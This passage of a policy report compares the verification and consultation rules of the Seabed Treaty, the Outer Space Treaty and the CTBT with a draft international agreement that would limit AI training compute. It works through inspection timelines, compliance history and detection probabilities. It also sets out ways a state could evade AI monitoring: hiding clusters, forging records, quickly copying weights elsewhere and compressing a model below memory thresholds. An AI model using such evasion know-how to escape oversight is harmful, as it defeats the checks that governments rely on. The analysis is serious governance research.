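This much access has only partial precedents. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors checked vehicles leaving missile factories but did not enter the factories. The IAEA monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras, plus other sensors and seals. Scher and colleagues cite domestic examples of inspectors working permanently inside private businesses. American regulators station two inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. A company that accepts its own government's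 inspectors might still object to those of a rival government.

One reason to ask for so much access is that mechanisms built into AI chips cannot yet monitor them reliably. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Chips whose location could be verified remotely would reveal less about a site, but they would need better protection against tampering. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip mechanisms able to withstand secret cheating by a state would take two to five years to develop. An agreement that started sooner would have to rely more on visits.

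Military and intelligence data centres might have fewer foreign visitors and more automated monitoring. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that treating these sites differently could seem unfair. Foreign visitors would also have less physical access to the places where a government could most easily run a secret project.

The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites. Any party could request one, and if the agreement's Executive Council approved, the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the requesting party would both have to approve the inspectors. Each country would receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the Council changed the limit. If intelligence services had a list of 200 suspicious buildings, one of which contained a hidden cluster,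 inspecting 20 at random would give a one in ten chance of finding it.

A more serious weakness is that the Council would initially have only two members, the United States and China, and would approve inspections by consensus. The draft makes no exception for a member whose territory would be inspected, so either could veto an inspection of itself. These are the two countries that most need to check on each other. Each would still have its own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned. Other parties would have no guarantee of receiving that information. The Seabed Treaty at least gives every party the same right to observe, even if few have the means to use it.

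The table compares the main provisions.

| Provision | Who may look | Where | Notice | May they enter or open? | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed Treaty, Article III | Any party, alone, with another party's help or through the UN | Other parties' seabed activities beyond 12 miles | None | No; inspection usually needs later agreement | The inside of installations; everything within 12 miles |
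| Outer Space Treaty, Article X | A party whose request another party accepts | Flights of space objects, probably its own | By agreement | No | The contents of satellites |
| Outer Space Treaty, Article XII | Any party, on a reciprocal basis | Installations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies | Reasonable advance notice | Yes, as visitors | Everything in Earth orbit |
| ABM Treaty, Article XII | The United States and the Soviet Union | Whatever their own satellites and other sensors could detect | None | No | Work that already took place indoors |
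| AI draft, declared sites | The technical body and the parties, with special roles for the United States and China | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB of memory | None; monitoring is continuous | Yes, with less access at sensitive sites | Smaller groups of chips |
| AI draft, challenge inspections | Inspectors acceptable to the host and the party making the request | Suspected sites in a party's territory | 24 hours | Yes | Sites where the United States or China vetoes an inspection; any beyond 20 a year |

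### Looking with and without consent

The lack of a right to observe in Earth orbit matters less than it might seem, because nobody owns outer space and an observer can enter it without permission. But an observer needs consent to look inside an object there, because the object still has an owner.

On land, verification requires consent much sooner. A satellite can photograph a data centre without permission, but inspectors need the government to let them in before they can read its electricity meter, count its chips or interview its technicians. The two treaties are close to what Coe and Vaynman call closed deals, which work without the host's help, while the AI draft would be very open.

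A treaty can record a government's consent to inspections in advance, but the government can still break its promise and keep inspectors out. Other states would know that it had refused, which might be reason enough to suspect it, but they could no longer see the chips. By contrast, a state that refuses to discuss an installation in international waters cannot so easily stop others from watching it.

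### A data centre on the seabed

If a party to the Seabed Treaty put an AI data centre on the seabed five miles off its own coast, Article III would give other parties no right to observe it, because the site would be within the 12-mile zone. If the country claimed 12 miles of territorial waters, foreign observers would need its permission to survey the site, much as they would on land.

At 20 miles, Article III would apply. Another party could send a submersible to film the vessel, follow its cables and measure the temperature of the water around it, as long as this did not disturb the data centre's work. The other party could not open the vessel or demand to know what the chips were doing.

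A state could not use the Seabed Treaty to pursue a suspicion about AI. The treaty bans weapons of mass destruction and facilities "specifically designed" for them, so a data centre on the seabed would be legal. Parties have to consult only about doubts over obligations under the treaty, and a training run that broke an AI ban would not violate any of those. The data centre's owner might even object that Article III allows observation only to check compliance with the treaty. The observing state could reply that it was also exercising the freedom of the high seas.

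It is less clear whether Article III of the Seabed Treaty applies if a private company owns the data centre, as is the case for most data centres on land. Article III covers the activities of "States Parties", and the treaty has no equivalent of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. A government could argue that a company's data centre was not its own activity and that Article III did not apply. An AI agreement that copied Article III would need to cover private owners explicitly.

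Article XII would open the same data centre to visitors if it were on the Moon, whether a government or a company owned it. Nobody would have a right to enter it in Earth orbit without the consent of the state that registered it.

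## What happens after a suspicion

Under the Seabed Treaty, a party that has observed a seabed installation and still doubts its purpose has no right to open it. Instead, a consultation clause sets out what parties must or may do when one doubts another's compliance. The steps range from a conversation between the two governments to referral to the UN Security Council. None of the steps has a deadline, and the suspected state can block the one that would reveal the most.

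### From doubt to the Security Council

The process under Article III(2) of the *Seabed Treaty* starts if "reasonable doubts remain" after observation. A party therefore has to observe the activity before it complains, although the treaty does not define a reasonable doubt or name anyone to judge whether one exists. The doubting party and the state responsible for the activity must then consult, but the treaty doesn't list what the suspected state has to disclose. A state asked about a sealed cylinder could reply that the cylinder holds earthquake sensors and offer no proof.

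If the doubts persist, the doubting party must notify all the other parties. Those concerned must then cooperate on "such further procedures for verification as may be agreed", which can include inspecting anything that might reasonably be a banned weapon or facility. Because the procedures must be agreed, the suspected state can stop the process. It would struggle to justify refusing all discussion, but it doesn't have to accept any particular inspection and can keep proposing weaker ones. States in the region and any other party that asks may join the talks. Their presence could make stalling more embarrassing, but it also means that more governments have to be satisfied.

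After an inspection or other agreed procedure, the accusing party must send the other parties a report, which no independent body checks. If the two sides never agree on a procedure, no report is required, and other governments may have only two conflicting accounts.

Article III(4) allows any party to refer the matter to the Security Council if a "serious question" remains. The Council "may take action" but doesn't have to, and any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. The United States, Russia and Britain, which keep the treaty's official documents, are all permanent members. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement. In 2024 Russia vetoed a resolution on nuclear weapons in space. Even when a veto is certain, a referral may be useful because it would make the suspected state defend itself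 in public.

A party that gives up on the process can withdraw from the seabed treaty with three months' notice, if it explains which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The *Outer Space Treaty* requires a year's notice but no explanation. Withdrawing would free the accuser to build the same weapon but would not help anyone find out what was in the cylinder.

### An installation without a known owner

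If an observer cannot tell who put an object on the seabed, Article III(3) of the Seabed Treaty requires the observer to notify and question the parties in the region and any others. If these inquiries identify a party as the owner, that party must consult and cooperate in the usual way. If they identify nobody, the observer may inspect the object after inviting states in the region and any other willing party to take part.

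This is the strongest right of inspection in the treaty, because the observer doesn't need the owner's agreement. If a state stays silent about its secret installation, others may open it. If the state claims ownership, it regains the power to refuse an inspection, but everyone will know whose installation it is.

An AI agreement could apply the same idea to chips held by shell companies, allowing inspectors to examine any group of chips that no party acknowledged. But the chips would be in a building in some country, and that country's government would control access even if it denied any connection with them.

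### A space clause about interference

The Outer Space Treaty has no procedure for a suspected breach of its weapons ban. Its main consultation clause, Article IX, covers "potentially harmful interference" with other parties' peaceful activities in space. A state that has reason to believe its own plans, or those of its nationals, would cause such interference must consult internationally before going ahead. A state worried about another's plans "may request consultation". The article doesn't expressly require the other state to agree, and it contains no deadline, right to inspect or reporting requirement.

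An undetonated nuclear warhead in orbit interferes with nothing. A worried government could argue that the weapon's planned use would damage other countries' satellites, as the Starfish Prime test did in 1962. But it would then have to show reason to believe both that the weapon existed and that its owner planned to use it, even though the weapon's presence in orbit is enough to breach Article IV.

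Space lawyers generally say that no state has formally used the right to request consultation, even after China in 2007 and Russia in 2021 destroyed their own satellites with missiles and scattered debris through busy orbits. Part of the reason may be the wording, which lets a state request consultation about an activity that another state has "planned". Governments often learn of such tests only when the debris appears, and by then they can protest but have no plan left to discuss.

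### Deadlines in the test-ban treaty

Negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1996, wrote a much faster procedure. The treaty would ban all nuclear explosions, including the underground ones that the 1963 treaty left legal. It is not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first, but its monitoring network already operates. Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, describe three formal ways to raise a concern:

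- A party can put a question directly to the suspected state, which must reply within 48 hours.
- It can ask the head of the treaty's technical staff for any relevant information they hold.
- It can go through the Executive Council, a body of 51 member states. The Council has 24 hours to pass the question on, the suspected state has 48 hours to answer, and the Council has another 24 hours to deliver the reply, for a total of 96 hours.

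A party that finds the answer inadequate can ask for more and then request a special meeting of the Council. It may also request an on-site inspection, which needs the votes of at least 30 Council members. To block the inspection, the suspected state would need 21 other members to also withhold their votes, or 22 if it had no seat on the Council.

A state can meet the deadlines with a false reply. Such a reply still helps investigators, because they can compare it with seismic records and satellite images. If a state says a tremor came from a mine explosion, for example, they can check whether there is a mine at that location.

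The procedure also has weaknesses that an AI agreement would probably share. States "should, whenever possible, first make every effort" to clarify a concern among themselves, and Chalmers and Wingo ask whether governments would agree on when every effort had been made. States may still request an inspection at any time, but a suspected state could tell wavering Council members that its accuser had skipped this step. The accuser may also need to win 30 votes using evidence from its own satellites or sensors, which it may be unwilling to show or other members may not trust. Evidence of a hidden data centre might come from a spy or a hacked network, which would make it even harder to share.

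Chalmers and Wingo also looked at disputes under the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, including the one over the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. They conclude that it is easier to build confidence in private than to resolve concerns in public, and that a formal request creates a public platform that governments can misuse. The CTBT is less complete than the seabed treaty in one respect. Chalmers and Wingo note that it is unclear whom the other parties would approach if somebody tested a weapon in international waters and left no clue to their identity.

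### Acting on ambiguous evidence about AI

The 24-hour challenge inspections in Scher and colleagues' draft would be much quicker than a seabed inspection. But either the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own, whereas a suspected state under the CTBT would need allies to block one.

Fast access is most valuable when the suspicion is well founded, but early evidence about AI will often be weak. The survey in the earlier example flagged about eleven buildings, only one of which contained a hidden cluster. Challenge inspections of all eleven would use more than half of a country's annual allowance and intrude on ten innocent owners.

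Clarification can reduce that burden. Suppose the verifier applies a different check to the flagged buildings, perhaps comparing electricity bills with the owners' explanations. If this check, like the survey, flags 90 per cent of buildings with a cluster and 1 per cent of those without, a building that fails both has about a 90 per cent chance of containing a cluster, up from 8 per cent after the survey alone, which makes an inspection much easier to justify.

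The calculation assumes that errors in the two checks are unrelated. A bakery might look like a data centre in both of two measurements of heat from the roof. Documents from the suspected government are a different kind of evidence, but a government that hides a data centre can also forge its bills. The most useful questions have answers that somebody else can test, such as which company supplied the cooling equipment.

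### The US–China incident channel

No international agreement limits the training of AI models, so there is no consultation clause to enforce such a limit. The nearest arrangement dates from September 2026, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. The White House used the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence" for the technology in general. *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese version, which refers to AI and sets the next round for November.

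The White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Stan reports that, before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

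The Chinese side appears to have seen the same gaps. In early October, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary informed by people close to the Chinese negotiators. It argued that the channel could not remain a verbal promise. The two countries needed to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to include, and what would happen if either country failed to report.

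Even with those details settled, the channel would differ from a consultation clause. The country whose model has caused trouble would send the alert, whereas consultation under the seabed treaty or the CTBT starts with the country that has doubts. A government that has lost control of a model may want to warn its rival, if only to avoid being blamed for an attack, but one that is secretly training a forbidden model has no such motive. Its rival could use the channel to ask about a suspicious building, but nothing made public so far would require an answer.

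American officials have also set political limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, and that he expected both sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described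 the next round as scheduled for November.

The Shenzhen meeting did produce one reported understanding on AI. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how this would work. The promise is also about the use of AI and would not limit how much computation either country uses for training.

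### A 90-day training run

Suppose a state starts a forbidden training run that will last 90 days, and another state becomes suspicious on day 30. The table shows how each set of rules would handle that suspicion if it covered AI. Only the 96 hours for a CTBT clarification and the 24 hours for access under the AI draft come from the texts. The other periods are invented and assume that everyone cooperates. They are 30 days for seabed-style consultation, 30 days to agree on an inspection, two weeks to mount that inspection, a week for a Council decision, and a week for CTBT inspectors to arrive.

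| Rules | Steps after day 30 | Inspectors arrive | Who can prevent the inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed | Consultation until day 60; talks about an inspection until day 90; preparation until day 104 | Day 104, after the run ends | The suspected state |
| Outer space, Article IX | A request for consultation, with no later steps | No inspection | Not applicable |
| CTBT | Clarification by day 34; a further reply by day 38; a vote by day 45; travel until day 52 | Day 52 | Any 22 of the 51 Council members |
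| AI draft | Council approval by day 37; access within 24 hours | Day 38 | The United States or China |
| US–China channel | An alert, if the state running the model sends one | No inspection | Not applicable |

Only the CTBT rules and the AI draft would bring inspectors to the site in time. A faster run, such as the 23-day one on 1,000 H100s described earlier, would end before inspectors arrived under the CTBT rules. If suspicion arose on day 8, inspectors would arrive on day 16 under the AI draft but on day 30 under the CTBT rules, a week too late.

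The speed of the procedure also determines how many checks can lead to an inspection in time. Suppose monitors check on days 30, 60 and 90 of the longer run, with a 20 per cent chance of noticing it each time. The CTBT rules take 22 days, so inspectors can arrive before the run ends if it is noticed on day 30 or day 60. The chance of that is 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent. Under the seabed rules, which take 74 days, the chance is zero. The AI draft takes only eight days but does no better than the CTBT rules, because a suspicion on day 90 still comes too late. It would do better only with more frequent monitoring.

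### When the inspectors come too late

If inspectors reach a seabed installation on day 104, the weapon is probably still there, and removing it ends whatever military advantage the owner gained from the delay.

Inspectors who reach a data centre on day 104 may find the same chips doing permitted work. If the site is undeclared, the chips are still evidence of a violation under the AI draft. At a declared site, the inspectors would depend on records, which the owner has had two weeks to alter. The owner may also have moved the model elsewhere. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy in less than half an hour.

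Destroying the data centre's copy would then achieve little unless inspectors could find the others. If they had a 90 per cent chance of finding each of ten hidden copies, independently of the rest, their chance of finding all ten would be only 35 per cent. They would also not know how many copies to look for. Inspectors who find a single installation on the seabed can at least confirm that it is gone.

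Late detection would still be useful, because a model needs chips to run. If a verifier controlled most of the world's AI chips, the owner of a stolen or hidden copy would struggle to use it at scale. Small-scale use would be harder to prevent. Compressed to one byte per weight, the same model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which fits within the 1,280 gigabytes of memory that the AI draft allows outside monitored sites.

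Even an inspection during the run may not undo the violation. Developers usually save the weights at intervals so that a crash doesn't destroy their work. By day 52 the owner could have a model trained with 58 per cent of the planned computation, and could try to finish training it elsewhere. If the plan was to use twice the permitted amount, the saved model would already be over the limit.

An agreement could reduce this problem by requiring the owner to pause the suspected work when consultation begins rather than after a finding. Innocent owners would bear the cost. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, 1,000 H100 chips cost about $31 million. If they last four years, leaving them idle for the 22 days of the CTBT procedure wastes about $470,000 of their value, not counting the delay to the owner's work. The parties could compensate owners for pauses on that scale. For a data centre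 with 100,000 chips, the figure would be $47 million, and a rival could make accusations just to slow the owner down.

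## What the compliance records show

In more than half a century, no government has publicly shown that another broke either ban. States may not have wanted the weapons, may have feared being caught, or may have cheated without anyone noticing. If they didn't want the weapons, the clean record is a poor guide to how well a ban would work on something they do want, such as powerful AI.

### Three quiet reviews

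The parties to the Seabed Treaty met to review it in 1977, 1983 and 1989. None of the conferences reported a violation, and there is no public record of any party using the consultation steps in Article III or taking a case to the Security Council. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *Seabed Treaty*, the parties decided in 1989 to wait until at least 1996 before meeting again. In 1992 the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, informally considered further measures and saw no need for a fourth review conference, and none has been convened since.

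Delegates at the conferences would probably have missed a violation. The treaty has no inspectors, so they had to rely on what governments told them. They also adopted their conclusions by consensus, which let any party block a finding against itself. The states' later loss of interest is more informative, because states that feared nuclear missiles on the seabed would have had a reason to keep meeting.

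### A bomb that stopped short of a full orbit

The first test of compliance with the Outer Space Treaty came within a month of its entry into force. On 3 November 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union was probably testing a fractional orbital bombardment system, or FOBS.

An ordinary intercontinental missile follows an arc that peaks about 800 miles (1,300 kilometres) up. McNamara (1967) explained in *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* that a FOBS rocket would instead put its warhead into an orbit only about 100 miles up. A braking engine would then bring the warhead down, generally before it had completed one orbit. The weapon could avoid some American early-warning radars, and the defenders could not work out its target until about three minutes before impact. But it would be less accurate and carry a smaller warhead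 than the same rocket used as an ordinary missile. McNamara thought it would be useful mainly for a surprise attack on bomber bases.

A reporter asked whether the United States and the Soviet Union had an agreement about weapons in space. McNamara replied that the Soviet Union had promised only to keep warheads out of "full orbit", so a fractional orbit was not a violation.

The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* recounts that officials disagreed about McNamara's reading of Article IV, which does not contain the word "full". Edward Welsh, the executive secretary of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, wrote the next day that an object is in orbit once it has enough height and speed to circle the Earth, even if somebody brings it down early. In his view, a test with a nuclear warhead would violate the treaty and a test without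 one would not.

Spurgeon Keeny, a White House adviser, agreed that the main point was the lack of any evidence of a warhead. But he thought the treaty's drafters had not meant to cover FOBS, and he saw a problem with McNamara's distinction. The Soviet rocket could clearly make several orbits. If the United States implied that several orbits would violate the treaty, it would have to decide what to do if a rocket made them with an unknown payload. Keeny advised his colleagues to play down the distinction.

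On 10 November the State Department sent its official answer to American diplomats around the world. The department said that the treaty bans putting objects carrying nuclear weapons into orbit, but not developing or testing systems that could carry them, and that there was no evidence of nuclear weapons in the Soviet tests. It added that even a test with a live warhead would have been legal, because the warhead would not have completed an orbit.

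The United States had other reasons to read the treaty narrowly. A White House draft statement warned that vague charges nobody could substantiate would invite the reply that Washington was using the treaty for political advantage. The Space Review also notes that the United States planned its own nuclear-armed interceptors that would explode in space. A treaty that outlawed every warhead passing through space would have outlawed those too.

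Starting in 1968, the Soviet Union deployed 18 launchers for its fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS). The United States could not yet detect a FOBS attack in August 1967, when Hughes (1967), in *Tests of Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS)*, told the secretary of state that a satellite detection system would be operating in 1970. That system reduced the element of surprise, and the Soviet Union later retired the weapon. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, would have explicitly banned fractional orbital missiles.

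The American interpretation of Article IV has lasted. The Space Review notes that when Russia developed the Sarmat, a new missile that can also attack over the South Pole, the State Department accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty with its new weapons but did not allege a breach of Article IV.

### Kosmos 2553 and the veto

In early February 2022 Russia launched the satellite Kosmos 2553 into an orbit about 2,000 kilometres up, where radiation is high and no other spacecraft operates. InternetUA's *«Фізику не підробиш»* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the case, reports that the Russian defence ministry said the satellite was for testing instruments under radiation. Mallory Stewart of the State Department disputed this in May 2024, saying the radiation there was stronger than in ordinary low orbits but not strong enough for the accelerated tests Russia described.

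American intelligence suspects that Kosmos 2553 was testing components for a nuclear anti-satellite weapon and was not itself a weapon. If so, it was legal under Article IV, which bans placing a nuclear weapon in orbit but not developing one for that purpose. The satellite has probably stopped working. LeoLabs, an American company that tracks objects in orbit by radar, first noticed anomalies in November 2024 and later concluded with high confidence that it was tumbling.

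The United States had made its wider allegation public in February 2024. John Kirby, a White House spokesman, said that Russia was pursuing an anti-satellite capability, and unnamed officials described it as nuclear, according to *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (Cook, 2026). President Vladimir Putin has denied the allegation.

On 24 April 2024 the UN Security Council voted on a resolution drafted by the United States and Japan. The draft would have reaffirmed the duty not to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. It also called on states not to develop such weapons specifically for orbit, which went further than the Outer Space Treaty. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia wanted the resolution to call for keeping all weapons out of space, but an amendment to that effect won only seven of the nine votes it needed.

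The veto is weak evidence that Russia was planning a violation. A government developing an orbital nuclear weapon would have wanted to block the resolution, but a government that objected to an American accusation or preferred a wider ban might have wanted to block it too.

Western warnings became more specific in 2026. In April General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said the United States was "very concerned" that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, though he was relying on unconfirmed intelligence (Broadband Breakfast, *U.S. Space Command Leader Concerned Russia Developing a Nuclear Anti-Satellite Weapon*, 2026). In October the US Defense Intelligence Agency reported that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon (David, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*, 2026).

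On 23 November German media reported that Western intelligence agencies expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S, perhaps as early as December. According to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Dismisses Reports About Alleged Nuclear-Armed Satellite Launch* (2026), the German investigation reported that Russia had assembled the satellite several years earlier, stored it near Moscow and could launch it within 60 days. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the claims were hardly worth taking seriously. Russia's embassy in Berlin insisted that the country's space activities were peaceful and legal.

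The German government did not confirm the reports but said it took them very seriously. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, promised to protect the alliance's territory, including in space (News Made Clear's *Nato’s Rutte pledges space defence after reports of Russian nuclear satellite* (2026)). In Cole's *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* (2026), Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear weapons, said he did not think there was evidence that Russia was putting anything nuclear in orbit.

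Even if Sputnik-S exists and carries a warhead, Russia can keep it in storage without violating Article IV, but launching it into orbit would be a violation. A rocket reaches orbit in minutes, so other governments would have to act on signs of preparation, while Russia could still truthfully say it had broken no rule. An AI agreement that banned only the use of a dangerous model would have the same weakness, because a state could legally train the model and keep it ready.

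### A gap in the register

Russia has also stopped telling the UN about its military satellites. The Registration Convention, in force since 1976, requires parties to report each registered object's launch date, basic orbit and general function. Militarnyi's *Russia Ends 60-Year Practice of Reporting Military Satellites to UN* (2026) traces the change to a Russian law that took effect on 1 January 2026. Jonathan McDowell, an American astrophysicist who tracks spacecraft, considers the change a violation of the convention. The first satellite Russia left out was Kosmos-2600, launched on 5 February.

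McDowell could identify the missing entry because rocket launches are hard to hide. Russia's report for February lists only a weather satellite, and anyone with a list of launches can see that the report is incomplete. A government that left a data centre off an AI register would be harder to catch, because no public list of new data centres is as reliable as the lists of launches.

### Poor weapons or good monitoring

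For most of the treaties' history, the banned weapons had little military value. A missile launcher on the seabed would have been immobile and hard to maintain, and submarines could already hide nuclear missiles at sea. In 1967 McNamara said that one weapon in orbit would be useless to the Soviet Union, because destroying the roughly 40 American bomber bases would take many warheads. Warheads in orbit would also have been exposed to attack.

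The recent allegations fit this explanation, because an orbital nuclear weapon is now more useful. Only 24 satellites were in orbit during the Starfish Prime test in 1962. Cole puts the number in low Earth orbit today at more than 13,000. FPRI's *Taking LEO off the Board* (2026) reports that Russian military thinkers regard commercial satellite internet networks such as Starlink as legitimate targets because the networks help Western and Ukrainian forces. A single bomb could disable thousands of small satellites that would be expensive to shoot down one by one.

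William Alberque, a former NATO official, told Cook that the weapon would probably also destroy Russia's own satellites and those of its allies, including China.

Fear of discovery may also have helped to prevent violations. In July 1963 American analysts estimated in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–9–63* (1963) that the Soviet Union could already launch one or a few nuclear-armed satellites with existing hardware. They expected to see tests of an accurate, reliable system at least a year or two before it was ready. American intelligence did detect the FOBS tests before the Soviet Union deployed the weapon, so it would probably have noticed a large orbital force too. But fear of discovery is a weaker explanation for the absence of even one orbiting warhead, because nobody could see inside a satellite.

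Many of the experts who met in Geneva in May 2026 to discuss verifying Article IV thought the greatest value of verification might be to deter violations, according to GCSP's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026). We can't tell from the historical record whether it did, because a state that fears discovery behaves the same way as one that doesn't want the weapon. The seabed offers a partial test, since few states could monitor it well. Its compliance record is at least as clean as that of space, which suggests that the low value of the banned weapons mattered more than monitoring.

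### What silence is worth

The remaining possibility is that somebody cheated and nobody noticed. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much reassurance a lack of reported violations should give. Let *p* be the chance of a violation before anyone looks, and *d* the detection probability. If there are no false alarms and nobody detects anything, the chance of a violation falls to

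*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

The absence of reported violations is good evidence of compliance only if monitors would probably have detected a violation. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 states, or 10 per cent, are cheating. If monitors detect 20 per cent of violations, 80 of the 980 states with no reported violation are cheating, or about 8 per cent. If monitors detect 90 per cent, the figure falls to 10 of 910, or about 1 per cent.

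Many years without a reported violation should be more reassuring than one, but only if each year brings a new chance of detection. If sensors miss a warhead because they can't detect it through a satellite's casing, they will miss it again the next year, so ten years of such checks may provide little more assurance than one.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, former officials and opened archives revealed a great deal about its weapons programmes, but no comparable evidence has emerged of Soviet nuclear weapons left in orbit or on the seabed. This makes a hidden Soviet violation less likely, though it isn't evidence of other states' compliance.

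### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It has no inspectors, although it bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons and so covers much earlier stages of a weapons programme than Article IV does.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which also did legitimate medical research. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

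In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it. The convention's parties held review conferences in 1980 and 1986, while the programme was running, and did not find the Soviet Union in breach at either one. This is another reason not to rely heavily on the seabed reviews.

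Much stronger evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention entered into force.

All three treaties had weak verification, but the Soviet Union cheated on the one that banned biological weapons, which its leaders valued. Some Soviet officials also believed that the United States was secretly continuing its own biological weapons programme. Biological weapons were also easier to hide, because the same equipment can grow microbes for vaccines or for weapons, and the laboratories were inside Soviet territory. We can't tell from this case whether the weapons' value or the ease of hiding them mattered more, but a secret AI project would be both valuable and easy to hide.

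The case also makes whistleblowers look less dependable. The Soviet programme had violated the convention for about 14 years before Pasechnik defected. If a secret project has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing someone who can expose it, the chance of exposure is 51 per cent over 14 years but only a little more than 1 per cent over a 90-day training run. The chance for a real AI project could be higher, because somebody might also talk during the months of preparation, and better protection for whistleblowers could raise the yearly chance.

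### Would a state cheat on an AI ban?

One view is that weakly verified bans are still worth having because they establish useful norms. The Soviet Union insisted that its FOBS would not complete an orbit, and it kept the weapons on the ground in peacetime. Russia now denies that it is preparing to put a nuclear weapon in orbit, but it might openly defend the idea if there were no treaty. The experts in Geneva all regarded Article IV as the cornerstone of the rules on nuclear weapons in space. They also saw promise in strengthening it through what states say and do, without renegotiating the treaty.

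Norms might restrain AI developers even more effectively. Companies do much of the leading work, and they need investors, customers and staff who can move to other employers. If governments wrote an international ban into their own laws, most companies would probably obey it, even without foreign inspections. A government could still run a secret project, but without the open commercial industry that now pays for much of the research.

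The opposing view is that the treaties lasted because states gave up little, and that AI is too valuable for the same approach to be safe. Governments that renounced nuclear weapons on the seabed still had submarines, but a government that renounced the most capable AI might have no substitute and could fall permanently behind if its rival cheated. A weakly verified ban would then do the most harm to the states that obeyed it.

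Suspicion alone could undermine an AI ban. A government might put the chance that its rival will cheat at 50 per cent because the banned capability is so valuable. If monitors with a 20 per cent chance of detecting cheating find nothing, that estimate should fall only to 44 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance of detection, it should fall to 9 per cent. A government that thinks its rival is almost as likely as not to be cheating has a strong reason to start its own secret project, as the Soviet belief about American biological weapons suggests.

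A government's incentive to cheat depends heavily on whether it thinks the banned AI would also endanger its owner. Suppose a state would gain 100 from a secret superintelligence that it could control and lose 1,000 from one that it could not. Leaving aside the chance of getting caught, the state can expect to gain from cheating only if the risk of losing control is below about 9 per cent. A government that puts the risk at 5 per cent expects to gain 45 by cheating, while one that puts it at 15 per cent expects to lose 65.

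Strong evidence that such systems are dangerous could therefore prevent some cheating without inspections. But it would have to convince every government able to build one, and the governments least worried about the danger would be the most likely to cheat. Governments could also change their views if developers found better ways to control AI, just as the value of a bomb in orbit changed when thousands of new satellites appeared.

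Some of the experts in Geneva suggested making violations less rewarding, for example by protecting satellites against radiation. For AI, governments could strengthen their defences against cyberattacks and share the benefits of permitted models. Both steps would reduce a cheating state's advantage over those that complied, but neither would help much if a secret model were far more capable than the permitted ones.

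## Searching satellites for a hidden warhead

In the 1960s the United States planned Program 922, a set of non-nuclear interceptors that would have flown close to foreign satellites and might have carried "nuclear material detectors". According to Porteous, the programme lost its funding during the Vietnam War without any test flights, so the United States had no way to inspect satellites when states adopted the Outer Space Treaty.

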